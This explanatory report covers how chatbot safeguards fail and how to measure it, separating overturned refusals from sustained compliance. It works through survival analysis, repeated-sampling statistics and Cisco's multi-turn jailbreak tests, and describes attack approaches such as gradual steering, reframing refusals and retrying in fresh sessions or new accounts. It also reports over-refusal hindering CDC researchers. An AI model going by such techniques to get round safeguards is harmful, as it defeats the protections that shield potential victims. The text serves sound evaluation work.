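# Overturned Refusals and Sustained Compliance: Measuring How Chatbot Safeguards Fail

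## Chatbot safeguards and the two ways they fail

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Widely used chatbots include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a large amount of text to write a plausible continuation of whatever it receives. Such a model can explain how to bake bread, but without further measures it can also explain things that help one person hurt another. A safeguard is any measure a company takes to stop a chatbot from giving harmful help.

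Chatbot safeguards can fail in two ways. In an overturned refusal, the chatbot refuses a request and then grants it when the user asks again. In sustained compliance, it keeps helping with a harmful aim over many requests, perhaps over many days. A news report that someone "got past the safeguards" can refer to either failure, and a company needs to know which one occurred to fix it.

### What stands between a request and an answer

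The innermost safeguard is trained refusal. Once a model can write, its developer trains it further on harmful requests and rewards replies that decline them. The refusal therefore comes from the same model that would otherwise have written the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the tests and safeguards for the company's flagship model, also describes adversarial training, in which the model is trained on attempts to get around its refusals before any user can make them. A model can also decline only the dangerous part of a request and answer the rest with caution, which OpenAI calls safe completion.

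OpenAI runs every conversation with Astra through a two-stage filter outside the model. The filter covers two areas of risk: biology and chemistry, and cybersecurity. A fast classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) checks whether the content touches either area. If it does, a slower model compares the reply with a list of threats and blocks it if it belongs to a high-risk category. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier tracks patterns in the model's internal activity as it writes. If it detects a suspicious pattern, the system stops sending text to the user, runs a separate check, and then either resumes or blocks the reply. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the filters so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request.

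A filter can also steer a reply instead of blocking it. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions to the background text that Claude receives. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the reply altogether.

A provider block occurs when an outside filter stops a chatbot's reply. Careful testers count blocks separately from refusals. The user gets no harmful text in either case, but a block doesn't show whether the model was about to comply. If it was, a single filter error would let the harmful text through.

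Companies can also delete a reply after the user has received it, though there is little public evidence about this practice. Two companies removed parts of chat histories during an undercover test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) lists removal of information among the safeguards the test triggered. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), however, reports that the auditors could not tell whether the removals were a safeguard or an error. Deletion also does not remove copies the user has already made.

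Account suspension applies to the person, or at least to the login. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes OpenAI's process for violence. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account, and trained staff then read the exchange in context and review the user's behaviour over time. If they find a serious enough breach, OpenAI closes the account, and it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. Short of a ban, it can add monitoring, restrict some capabilities or move the account to stricter blocking. *Safety checks*, an OpenAI guide for developers, describes similar escalating steps for businesses that build products on the company's models. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high-risk threshold gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access to GPT-5 if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days.

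So trained refusals and filters act on a single message or reply, though both may take earlier messages into account. Deletion acts on a reply, or on a stretch of conversation, that already exists. Suspension acts on an account. A few measures act on a whole conversation and nothing beyond it. Claude, for instance, can end a conversation, after which the user can send nothing more in that thread. The user can, however, edit and retry earlier messages or start a new chat at once, as eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations* points out. (Anthropic gave the possible welfare of the model as its main reason for the feature, so it would be unfair to judge it purely as a safeguard.)

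The levels interact. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI switches the model to a stricter boundary for accounts it assesses as higher risk, and the model then refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests. A user's past activity can therefore change the reply to a single message.

### Turns, conversations, sessions and memory

A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply to it. A conversation is a series of turns. The software sends the model the earlier turns along with each new message, so each reply can depend on them. A session begins when a user or tester opens a new, empty conversation.

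Chatbots can now carry information from earlier conversations into a new one. Chat history stores old conversations, which a user can reopen and continue without starting a new session. The chatbot can also draw on this history in a new conversation. Saved memory holds particular details about the user. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that ChatGPT has a separate setting for each: "saved memories" covers details the user has explicitly asked it to keep, and "chat history" covers information from past chats. The user can turn on saved memories alone, both settings or neither. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* also lists custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, and cautions that memory does not retain every detail of every conversation.

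Claude's memory works somewhat differently. It saves notes by topic during a chat, so a fact from one conversation is available in the next, and it keeps a separate memory for each project (Anthropic, *How does Claude’s memory work?*).

Users can turn much of this off, but some of the settings do less than a tester might assume. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat FAQ*, a temporary chat in ChatGPT creates no memories but can use existing ones if the user picks the personalised version. In Claude, a user can turn memory off for one chat, but that chat stays in the history, and Anthropic notes that Claude can find it when searching past chats from another conversation. A tester repeating a test in twelve fresh sessions therefore has to record these settings, because the sessions may behave like one interrupted conversation if memory is on and are closer to independent if both memory and history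 are off.

The information a model can see is also separate from what the company keeps for safety purposes. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier conversations that bear on a serious risk. A model trained for safety work writes them, OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and they are not part of the user's personal memory. As of May 2026, they covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI said it might later try similar methods in biology and cybersecurity.

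### One tutor, two failures

Suppose a school gives its pupils a chatbot tutor. The tutor may explain, correct and quiz, but it may not write coursework for a pupil to hand in.

An overturned refusal, also called a single-refusal failure, occurs when a chatbot refuses a request and then complies with the same request later in the same conversation. For example, a pupil asks a tutoring chatbot for a finished essay on the Hanseatic League, and it refuses. She asks again and gives a reason, and it refuses again. On her third message, it writes the essay.

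Each part of the definition excludes a case. If the tutor had kept refusing to write the essay but offered a reading list, the refusal would have held, because a reading list is permissible help. If the pupil had closed the chat and got the essay on her first try in a new one, the safeguard would have failed, but the tutor would not have reversed a refusal within that conversation. If a filter had blocked the essay before it reached her screen, the tester would have recorded a provider block.

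Later in the term, the same pupil has a long paper due. On twelve separate days, she opens a new conversation and asks the tutor to write another page, and each time it does. She ends up with a paper she did not write. Because the tutor never refused, a test that checks only for overturned refusals would find nothing wrong on any of the twelve days. This failure is called sustained compliance, which is compliance that continues over further requests or recurs across sessions.

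Gradual steering falls between the two kinds of failure. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) describes users who steer a chatbot towards harmful content in small, seemingly harmless steps, avoiding the direct request that would trigger a safeguard. Researchers at Cisco needed no more than five turns of gradual steering to get past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to a Digital Trends report on a Wall Street Journal investigation. Safeguards can therefore fail over a conversation when they might have held against a single message. This counts as an overturned refusal only if the chatbot refused the request at some point. If it never refused, the tester has found compliance on a late turn but does not yet know whether the chatbot would have kept helping.

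### What "sustained" can mean

The word "sustained" covers three different things, and the pupil's dealings with the tutor can illustrate all of them.

A chatbot can also keep helping within one conversation. The pupil gets her essay on the third message, then asks for a bibliography, a shorter version and a speech on the same subject, and the tutor provides all three. The tutor's earlier compliance remains in the model's context throughout. A tester needs only one transcript to observe this, but has to continue the conversation after the first harmful answer, where many tests would stop.

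The same request can succeed again in fresh sessions. Suppose the pupil asks for the same Hanseatic essay in twelve new conversations and gets it in nine. The later copies are of little use to her, but they are quite useful to a tester, because a language model's replies vary from one run to the next and a single success might have been luck. Nine successes in twelve point to a weakness that users can count on. A tester could establish this in an afternoon, without needing a user to return.

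Help can also accumulate over several sessions towards one goal, as with the twelve pages of the long paper. This is the hardest kind to observe, because someone has to connect the sessions and recognise the goal. It is also harder to say what counts as compliance. If the pupil asks the tutor to write a page each day, every reply breaks the school's rule. But she could ask for a list of possible arguments one day, a smoother version of a sentence another day, and a way to link two paragraphs on a third. The tutor is allowed to do each of these things, so a grader (the person or model that labels each reply) who read the replies one at a time would pass them all, and would find the breach only by reading them together.

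OpenAI and Anthropic both describe this problem in real misuse. In its analysis of cybersecurity threats, OpenAI warns that someone can assemble harmful work from "individually permissible steps" spread over several sessions, accounts or products. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for each account to find behaviour that might look like a violation "only in aggregate". Neither description gives a figure for how often this happens.

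### Different failures, different remedies

The natural remedy for an overturned refusal is to train a firmer one. In OpenAI's test on a fixed set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts, Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company tested the model alone, with the production filters off. But firmer refusal does little about the pupil who asks for one smoother sentence a day, because no single request contains anything to refuse. Catching her requires a safeguard that works on whole conversations or accounts.

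For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI goes further and treats repeated help as the main danger. In the Astra system card, it says it is less concerned about a single reply that gets past one layer of defence, because it hypothesises that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over several steps. OpenAI therefore relies on refusals, blocks and bans together to make that help harder to get. The argument is plausible for a long technical project, but it is much weaker where one answer is enough to do the harm, because there an overturned refusal is serious by itself.

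The remedies also overlap. A model can refuse because of an earlier conversation if the system tells it what happened there, which is the purpose of the safety summaries. In OpenAI's internal tests of difficult multi-conversation cases with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. In long single conversations, the gains were 16% and 50% respectively. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates with these gains, so it is unclear how often the model still failed. The model is still trained to refuse, among other careful responses, but it needs the summaries to take earlier conversations into account.

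Account-level measures depend on the company knowing that two sessions belong to the same person. Someone can avoid them by opening a second account, unless the company notices. Linking sessions is even harder when people use a chatbot through another firm's product. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that such firms attach a stable label to each end user. It also asks them to have their own controls to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

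The remedies also burden different people. Firmer refusals affect everyone who asks about the subject. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra declined 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should decline, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. SecureBio counted provider blocks and refusals together, so the figures do not show which was responsible. Digital Trends reports that Anthropic's restrictions on Claude also hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working on a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. Account enforcement affects only the few users it flags, but it affects them heavily, and some are flagged wrongly. OpenAI calls it "a coarse tool" and has expanded its vetted-access programmes for security researchers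 partly for that reason.

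## Turning the two failures into numbers

Overturned refusals and sustained compliance need different remedies, and testers can't tell from one overall failure rate whether either remedy is working. They need to measure each failure separately.

### Counting overturned refusals

Suppose a tester sends a batch of harmful requests, each in a new conversation. First-reply compliance, C, is the share of requests the chatbot grants in its first reply. Wherever it refuses, the tester keeps asking, up to some turn T. The overturned share, O, is the share of those refusals that have given way by turn T. Eventual compliance, E, is the share of all the requests that the chatbot has granted by then:

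E = C + (1 − C) × O

Suppose the chatbot receives 100 requests and complies with 10 at once, so C is 10%. It refuses the other 90 but has complied with 36 of them by turn five, so O is 40%. It has then complied with 46 requests in total, which matches the formula: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.46.

A company can't tell from E alone what to fix. A chatbot that grants 40% of requests at once and later reverses only 10% of its refusals also ends at 46%. It needs to refuse more often, while the one in the example mostly needs to stick to the refusals it already gives.

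The formula assumes that every first reply is either compliance or a refusal. If an outside filter had blocked 20 of the 100 replies, only 70 would be refusals, and the tester would have to multiply O by 70% instead of 90%. The tester would also have to count any later compliance in the 20 blocked conversations separately.

O can also mislead when a tester compares two chatbots, because its denominator is the number of requests each chatbot refused at first. Imagine that 20 of the 100 requests are borderline. Chatbot A grants those 20 at once, refuses the other 80 and later complies with 8 of them, so its O is 10%. Chatbot B refuses all 100, then later complies with the 20 borderline requests and the same 8 others. Its O is 28%, nearly three times as high, even though both chatbots end up giving the same 28 harmful answers and chatbot B gives none of them at the first request. A tester can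 avoid this problem by publishing C, O and E together.

### Following refusals turn by turn

O shows where the conversations stand at turn T but not how they got there. For that, testers can borrow survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. The survival curve gives the share of conversations in which the chatbot is still refusing after each turn. The per-turn failure rate, which statisticians call the hazard, is the share that fail at a given turn out of those that had held until then. The 36 overturned refusals might fall like this:

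| Turn | Refusing before this turn | Comply at this turn | Per-turn failure rate | Share of the 90 still refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 18 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% | 70% |
| 4 | 63 | 6 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 5 | 57 | 3 | 5.3% | 60% |

Each point on the curve is the product of the shares that held at each turn so far. After turn three, it is 0.80 × 0.875 = 0.70. After turn five, it is 0.60, so O is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

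A steady failure rate of about 12% per turn would also give an O of 40% at turn five, but O would then reach about 68% by turn ten, whereas in the table the failures have nearly stopped. The requests the chatbot gives in to most easily leave the count first, so later turns contain a larger share of requests it tends to keep refusing. The failure rate can therefore fall even if the chatbot doesn't get firmer as the conversation goes on.

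Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, applied survival analysis to nine language models, using factual questions instead of harmful requests. They kept only conversations in which the first answer was correct, then sent up to eight messages pressing the model to change it, and recorded the first wrong answer. They excluded wrong first answers, just as O excludes compliance in the first reply. An abrupt shift between consecutive messages sharply raised the failure rate. A large total drift over the conversation was associated with a lower failure rate, which the researchers took as a sign of adaptation. Selection could also explain this, since a model that has held through several shifts may have had an easier question.

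A survival curve can also describe E, depending on which conversations the tester includes. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, marks failure at the first turn where a reply's safety score drops below a threshold, whether or not the model refused earlier. A model that immediately gives an unsafe answer therefore fails at turn one, and the share of conversations lost from the curve is closer to E than to O.

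In the example, the chatbot is still refusing in 54 conversations when the test ends after turn five, so the tester knows only that any failure would have come later. Statisticians call such observations right-censored. It is accurate to describe these conversations as "still refusing at turn five", but not as "safe". Every test has a cutoff. Li and colleagues stopped after eight follow-up messages, *SaFeR-Steer* after ten turns, and *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) after twenty steps.

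The last of these studies also reports an average survival time, capped at the test's turn limit. In the example, the 90 refused conversations contain 336 refusing turns, or 3.7 each out of a possible five. A longer test would raise that average even for the same chatbot, so averages are comparable only between tests with the same limit.

Conversations may also break off at different points. Suppose the chatbot is still refusing in 72 conversations after turn two, and the tester's connection then fails in 12 of them. At turn three, the chatbot complies in 6 of the remaining 60. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard way to draw survival curves, uses each conversation for as long as the tester could observe it. The failure rate at turn three is therefore 6 in 60, or 10%, and the curve falls from 80% to 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%. Counting the 12 interrupted conversations as lasting refusals would give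 73%, and excluding them entirely would give 69%.

This works only if the interruptions are unrelated to the chance of failure. That is probably true of dropped connections but not of account suspensions, because the company is likely to suspend testers during the conversations closest to producing harmful text.

### Counting help that continues

The survival curve follows a conversation only until the chatbot first complies. Sustained compliance concerns what happens after that, and its natural measure within a conversation is the share of later harmful requests that the chatbot fulfills. The tutor fulfilled all three of the pupil's requests after her essay, so its share is 100%. If it had refused one of them, the share would have been 67%.

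The tester has to decide how to average this share over many conversations. Suppose one user makes 20 further requests and the chatbot meets them all, while four other users make two each and get nothing. Across all 28 requests, the chatbot met 71%, but the average share per conversation is only 20%. A single persistent user can account for most of the gap between the two figures.

A tester can send the same request in k fresh conversations and calculate the chance that it succeeds at least once and the chance that it succeeds every time. The second measure comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, where consistent success is desirable. In a test of safeguards, it means that users can rely on the harmful help. The first measure is more useful for harms that need only one answer, and the second for long projects.

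If every session is independent and has the same success rate p, the formulas are short:

- at least one success in k sessions: 1 − (1 − p)^k
- success in all k sessions: p^k

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how quickly the first of these grows. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. For this reason they advise testers to report cumulative failure over repeated attempts. They also warn that the formula need not fit attackers who change their approach as they go, or requests that differ in difficulty. (A grader's occasional false alarms add up over 90 tries in the same way.)

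A tester with real results doesn't have to assume a value for p. The tutor wrote an essay in nine of twelve fresh sessions. Those twelve sessions contain 220 possible groups of three, and the tutor complied all three times in 84 of them, so the estimated chance of three successes in three sessions is 84/220, or 38%. In general, with c successes in n sessions, the estimated chance of k successes in k sessions is the number of ways to choose k sessions from c, divided by the number of ways to choose k from n. To estimate the chance of at least one success, the tester subtracts the share of groups that contain only failures from 1. One of the 220 groups contains only failures, so the estimate is more than 99%.

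Cubing the observed rate of 75% would be quicker, but it gives 42%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that this shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average because it can count the same observed session more than once, treating a repeated success as a new one. With twelve sessions, the group method can't give an estimate for twenty unless the tester assumes something about how success rates vary.

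### Two chatbots that comply one time in five

Two hypothetical chatbots, Random and Fixed, each comply in 20% of single sessions. With Random, every request has a one-in-five chance of success each time a user sends it. With Fixed, one fifth of requests always succeed and the rest always fail.

A tester can't tell Random from Fixed by sending each request once, but the results differ sharply over ten sessions. With Random, a request has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of succeeding at least once and about a one in ten million chance of succeeding every time. With Fixed, both figures are 20%, however many sessions the tester runs.

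Someone with a particular harmful request will probably get an answer from Random by asking again, but can't count on getting another. Fixed will either always refuse that person or help every day for as long as the account stays open. The company could repair Fixed by finding the requests that succeed and training the model on them, but to repair Random it would have to lower the success rate of all harmful requests.

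Most real chatbots probably fall somewhere between the two. A third chatbot, Mixed, represents them. It also complies 20% of the time on average, but some requests nearly always succeed, many almost never do, and some vary from run to run. The correlation in the table measures how similar the outcomes of two runs of the same request are. It ranges from 0, when one run's outcome doesn't help predict the next, to 1, when every run of a request has the same outcome.

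| Chatbot | Single session | At least once in ten | All ten | Correlation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | 89% | almost 0% | 0 |
| Mixed | 20% | 46% | 3% | 0.5 |
| Fixed | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1 |

The figures for Mixed assume that success rates across requests follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters 0.2 and 0.8. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same family to predict how many requests will succeed at least once in a large number of tries. In its model, the share of requests that have never succeeded shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of tries and α is the first Beta parameter. When α is small, many requests have success rates close to zero, so this share shrinks slowly. For Mixed, 46% of requests succeed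 at least once in ten tries and about 78% in a thousand, while Random would be above 99% after 25 tries.

Because α differs from one kind of test to another, a ranking based on single tries may change with more tries. Feng and colleagues found that one attack method trailed another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Their best estimator used 100 tries per request to predict the results of 1,000 tries, with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. The prediction applies only to the mix of requests they tested, because a different mix would have its own α.

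*FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a set of audit tasks unrelated to safeguards, includes a real pair of models much like Random and Fixed. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each passed 29% of single runs, but GLM-5.2 passed all eight runs on 16% of tasks, and Kimi K3 on 0%. Kimi K3 was not purely random, because it passed two out of two runs on 17% of tasks, and independent runs would have given about 8%. The two-run figures imply correlations of about 0.6 for GLM-5.2 and 0.4 for Kimi K3.

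For refusals, the best comparable evidence comes from small open models. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four of them, twenty times each, with different random seeds and settings for how much the wording may vary. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one of the three labels (refusal, partial compliance and compliance). The rest received the same label all twenty times, so these models are closer to Fixed than to Random. Still, for the one model that Larsen checked in detail, a single run matched the result of repeated runs only 92.5% of the time. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, so plainly dangerous requests may be more stable than these figures suggest.

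### Why ten repeats are not ten tests

Suppose a tester runs 50 requests ten times each and reports "500 tests". That count is fair for Random, because every run adds new information. For Fixed, the nine repeats of each request add none, so the tester effectively has 50 tests.

Survey statisticians handle the cases in between with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to Kish. If each request is run m times and the correlation between runs is ρ, the design effect is 1 + ρ × (m − 1). Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would carry the same information. With ten runs per request and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, so 500 runs carry about as much information as 500 / 5.5 ≈ 91 independent tests.

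Repeating the same requests soon adds little information. If the results of repeated runs of a request have a correlation of 0.5, fifty requests can't give more information than 100 independent tests, even if the tester runs each one a thousand times. Running 500 different requests once each would be equivalent to 500 independent tests.

Repeating each request reduces only one of the two sources of error. If the average success rate is 20%, the variance of a single result is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. With a correlation of 0.5, half of that (0.08) comes from differences between requests and half from chance differences between runs. Averaging ten runs per request cuts the chance part to 0.008 but doesn't change the other 0.08. With 50 requests, the variance of the overall average is therefore 0.088 / 50, which gives a standard error of 4.2 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about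 12% to 28%. A tester who treated the 500 runs as independent would calculate a standard error of 1.8 points and an interval from 16.5% to 23.5%.

Other fields have long had this problem. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses the design effect to work out how many more students a trial needs if it assigns whole seminar groups instead of individuals. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which all the patients in a practice are identical and measuring more than one is pointless. Most correlations in educational studies lie between 0 and 0.20. The values from the audit tasks are well above that, so ignoring the repeats may be a worse mistake in tests of language models than in tests of students.

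In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) explained to AI researchers that several answers to one question are not independent, and advised averaging the runs of each question before calculating the standard error across questions. The same problem arises when a test contains groups of related questions. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping made the standard error about three times as large. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu also found that treating all the runs as independent made the standard error nearly three times too small.

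Attacks can also be grouped by conversation. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports a Cisco test with 6,986 multi-turn attacks from 1,456 conversations, or about 4.8 per conversation. If the outcomes of attacks within a conversation had a correlation of 0.5, the attacks would be worth roughly 2,400 independent tests. That is still a large sample, but comparing two models would require wider margins of error than the count of 6,986 suggests.

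One remedy is to resample whole requests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran 60 requests ten times under each condition. To calculate the uncertainty, he drew 60 requests at random, allowing repeats, kept all the runs of each, and repeated this 10,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much the average depends on which requests were in the test. Most of the variation in his experiment came from real differences between requests, so precision depended on the number of requests rather than the number of runs. Methods that correct for grouping also become unreliable when there are few groups, and *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum.

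Repeats are still useful. If a company cares only about a fixed list of 50 requests, it can measure the average for that list as precisely as it likes by adding runs. Only repeats can distinguish Random from Fixed. Two runs are enough to begin, since Random would comply both times on 4% of requests and Fixed on 20%. A tester who wants to measure sustained compliance therefore has to divide the budget between new requests, to measure how widely the safeguards fail, and repeats, to measure how consistently they fail on the same request.

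### When no test fails

A tester may also see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would produce no failures at least 5% of the time is close to 3/n, which is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. After 100 tests without a failure, the failure rate could be as high as 3%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging whether treatments are safe, recommends the approximation for samples of more than 30. For ten tests, the approximation gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* offers a formula for other confidence levels. At 99%, the 3 becomes about 4.6.

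For overturned refusals, n is the number of refusals the tester tried to overturn. If a chatbot refuses 90 of 100 requests and none of the 90 refusals is overturned by turn five, the upper limit for O at turn five is 3/90, or 3.3%.

An upper limit of 3% still leaves room for substantial risk, because a user can try as often as the tester did. At a failure rate of 3%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Software can also make a result with no successes look more certain than it is. Milletarì and Kundu note that the usual formula then gives a standard error of exactly zero, which does not mean that the true rate is zero.

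Repeated runs also weaken this bound. Suppose 50 requests, run ten times each, produce no failures. The limit on the average failure rate for those 50 requests is 3/500, or 0.6%. For harmful requests in general, the tester can't estimate the correlation between runs because all the results are the same, so the cautious choice is to count only the 50 requests. The limit is then 3/50, or 6%.

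## Laboratory tests that compare one message with many

Laboratory testers usually compare how often a model gives harmful help in reply to one message with how often it does so over several turns. If both tests use the same requests, the first rate is first-reply compliance (C), the second is eventual compliance (E), and the difference comes from overturned refusals. But several of the best-known comparisons use different requests in the two tests, which makes the difference harder to interpret.

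### Cisco's tests of commercial and open models

The largest of these comparisons comes from Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products. In a May 2026 report, Conley and Chang compared 15 commercial models from five companies. Each model received 2,006 single messages, or 30,090 in all. The 6,986 multi-turn attacks come to about 466 per model, spread over an average of 97 conversations. The attacker could change its approach after each reply. Conley and Chang don't state a turn limit.

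The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. For four of the Claude models, the single-turn column shows the range for the whole Claude family.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
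| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.19–3.64% | 16.20% | +12.6 to +14.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.19–3.64% | 13.53% | +9.9 to +11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.19–3.64% | 13.36% | +9.7 to +11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.19–3.64% | 12.97% | +9.3 to +10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
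| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The other two models, GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 Mini, had multi-turn rates of 12.61% and 12.18%, each within 15 points of its single-turn rate.

The models rank very differently on the two tests. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest attack success rate for single messages but the lowest of all 15 models for multi-turn attacks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro resisted single messages better than any of the three Nova models, but over several turns only Grok with reasoning off did worse. GPT-5.4 resisted single messages about as well as the Claude models, but multi-turn attacks succeeded against it more than twice as often as against Claude Opus 4.5. The seven models with attack success rates between 11% and 17% are mostly too close to rank. With about 466 attacks each, the margin of error is around three points, even before any correction for attacks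 grouped in the same conversation.

The Nova results also show that the two columns can't be C and E for the same requests. E can never be lower than C, but Nova Lite's multi-turn rate is almost 35 points lower than its single-turn rate. The two tests must therefore differ in what the attacker asked for, how it asked, or how Cisco counted the successes. Cisco built its collection partly from prompts with high success rates, and many of the single messages already disguise the request in some way. The single-turn test therefore measures how a model responds to disguised attacks, and is weak evidence of how it responds to a plain request.

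Cisco calculates its success rates per attack rather than per conversation. If exactly one of the roughly 4.8 attacks in each conversation succeeded, a model's rate would be only about 21%, even though every conversation had produced harmful help. GPT-5.4's rate of 24.68% could mean that every attack succeeded in about a quarter of its conversations, or that about one attack succeeded in each conversation.

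The attacks also differ in seriousness, with categories ranging from "murder" and "bomb threats" to "branded content" and attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. Across all the models, multi-turn attacks succeeded 61.33% of the time for "murder" and 3.70% for "bomb threats". Most categories had only five attacks per model, so Conley and Chang warn against comparing individual models by category.

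They also relied on Cisco's existing success labels without regrading the replies, and they placed the mix of human and automated grading and the agreement between graders outside the scope of their report. Independent grading would be especially useful because Cisco has a commercial interest in the results. In its summary, Cisco concludes that protection has to come from outside the model and links the findings to its AI Defense product.

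The results for Grok 4.1 Fast are easier to interpret because Cisco used the same prompts and changed only one setting. Turning on reasoning, which lets the model work through a problem before it answers, cut the multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47%. The single-turn rate fell by only about ten percentage points. A user who knows the model's name but not whether reasoning is on therefore can't tell which multi-turn rate applies.

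Cisco tested models without the extra safeguards that a finished product might have. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang argues that such safeguards reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Some may still have been active in Cisco's tests, because some cloud providers have filters that a tester can't turn off, as Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explain in their introduction to Cisco's public security leaderboard. Some apparent refusals may therefore have been blocks by the provider.

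The leaderboard score gives equal weight to resisting single messages and resisting multi-turn attacks. By that formula, the rates in the May 2026 report would give Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Lite almost the same score, about 54 out of 100. But Gemini 3 Pro resisted 82% of single messages and 27% of multi-turn attacks, while Nova Lite resisted 36% and 71%, so a company choosing between them would need both rates for each model.

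### The earlier study of 499 conversations

Six months earlier, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) compared eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*. They used Cisco's own testing product, with one language model as the attacker and another as the grader. Each model received 1,024 single messages. The multi-turn test used 499 simulated conversations of five to ten exchanges each, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Weaknesses in Open-Weight LLM Models*.

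The average success rate rose from 13.11% for single-message attacks to 64.21% for multi-turn attacks. It rose for every model, with the largest percentage-point increase for Qwen3-32B (from 12.70% to 86.18%) and the smallest for Gemma 3 1B (from 15.33% to 25.86%). Cisco describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, but its figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Microsoft's Phi-4.

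Desmarais reports in the Euronews article *Most safety precautions for AI tools can be bypassed* that the attacks succeeded in 64% of conversations, which is probably a misreading. If Cisco divided the 499 conversations evenly, each model had about 62, or about 12 for each of the five attack strategies. No number of successes out of 12 gives the 94.78% that Cisco reports for one strategy against Mistral Large-2. The rates are more likely percentages of attempts within conversations, as in the 2026 study.

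One of the five strategies, "refusal reframe", comes close to testing overturned refusals because the attacker works on a refusal the model has already given. It was the most successful strategy against Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma. It was the least successful against Mistral Large-2, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3-32B, although it still worked in more than 80% of attacks. These rates are shares of attacks rather than of refusals, so they do not measure the overturned share, O.

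A multi-turn attacker also gets more tries than someone who sends one message. At the average single-turn rate of 13.11%, five independent tries in fresh conversations would produce at least one success about half the time, and ten tries about three-quarters of the time. Real repeats would succeed less often because their outcomes are correlated. Still, to measure how much the conversation itself contributes, a tester should give the single-turn attacker the same number of messages, each in a new conversation. Otherwise, part of the increase may come from trying more often.

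### Simulated patients who push back

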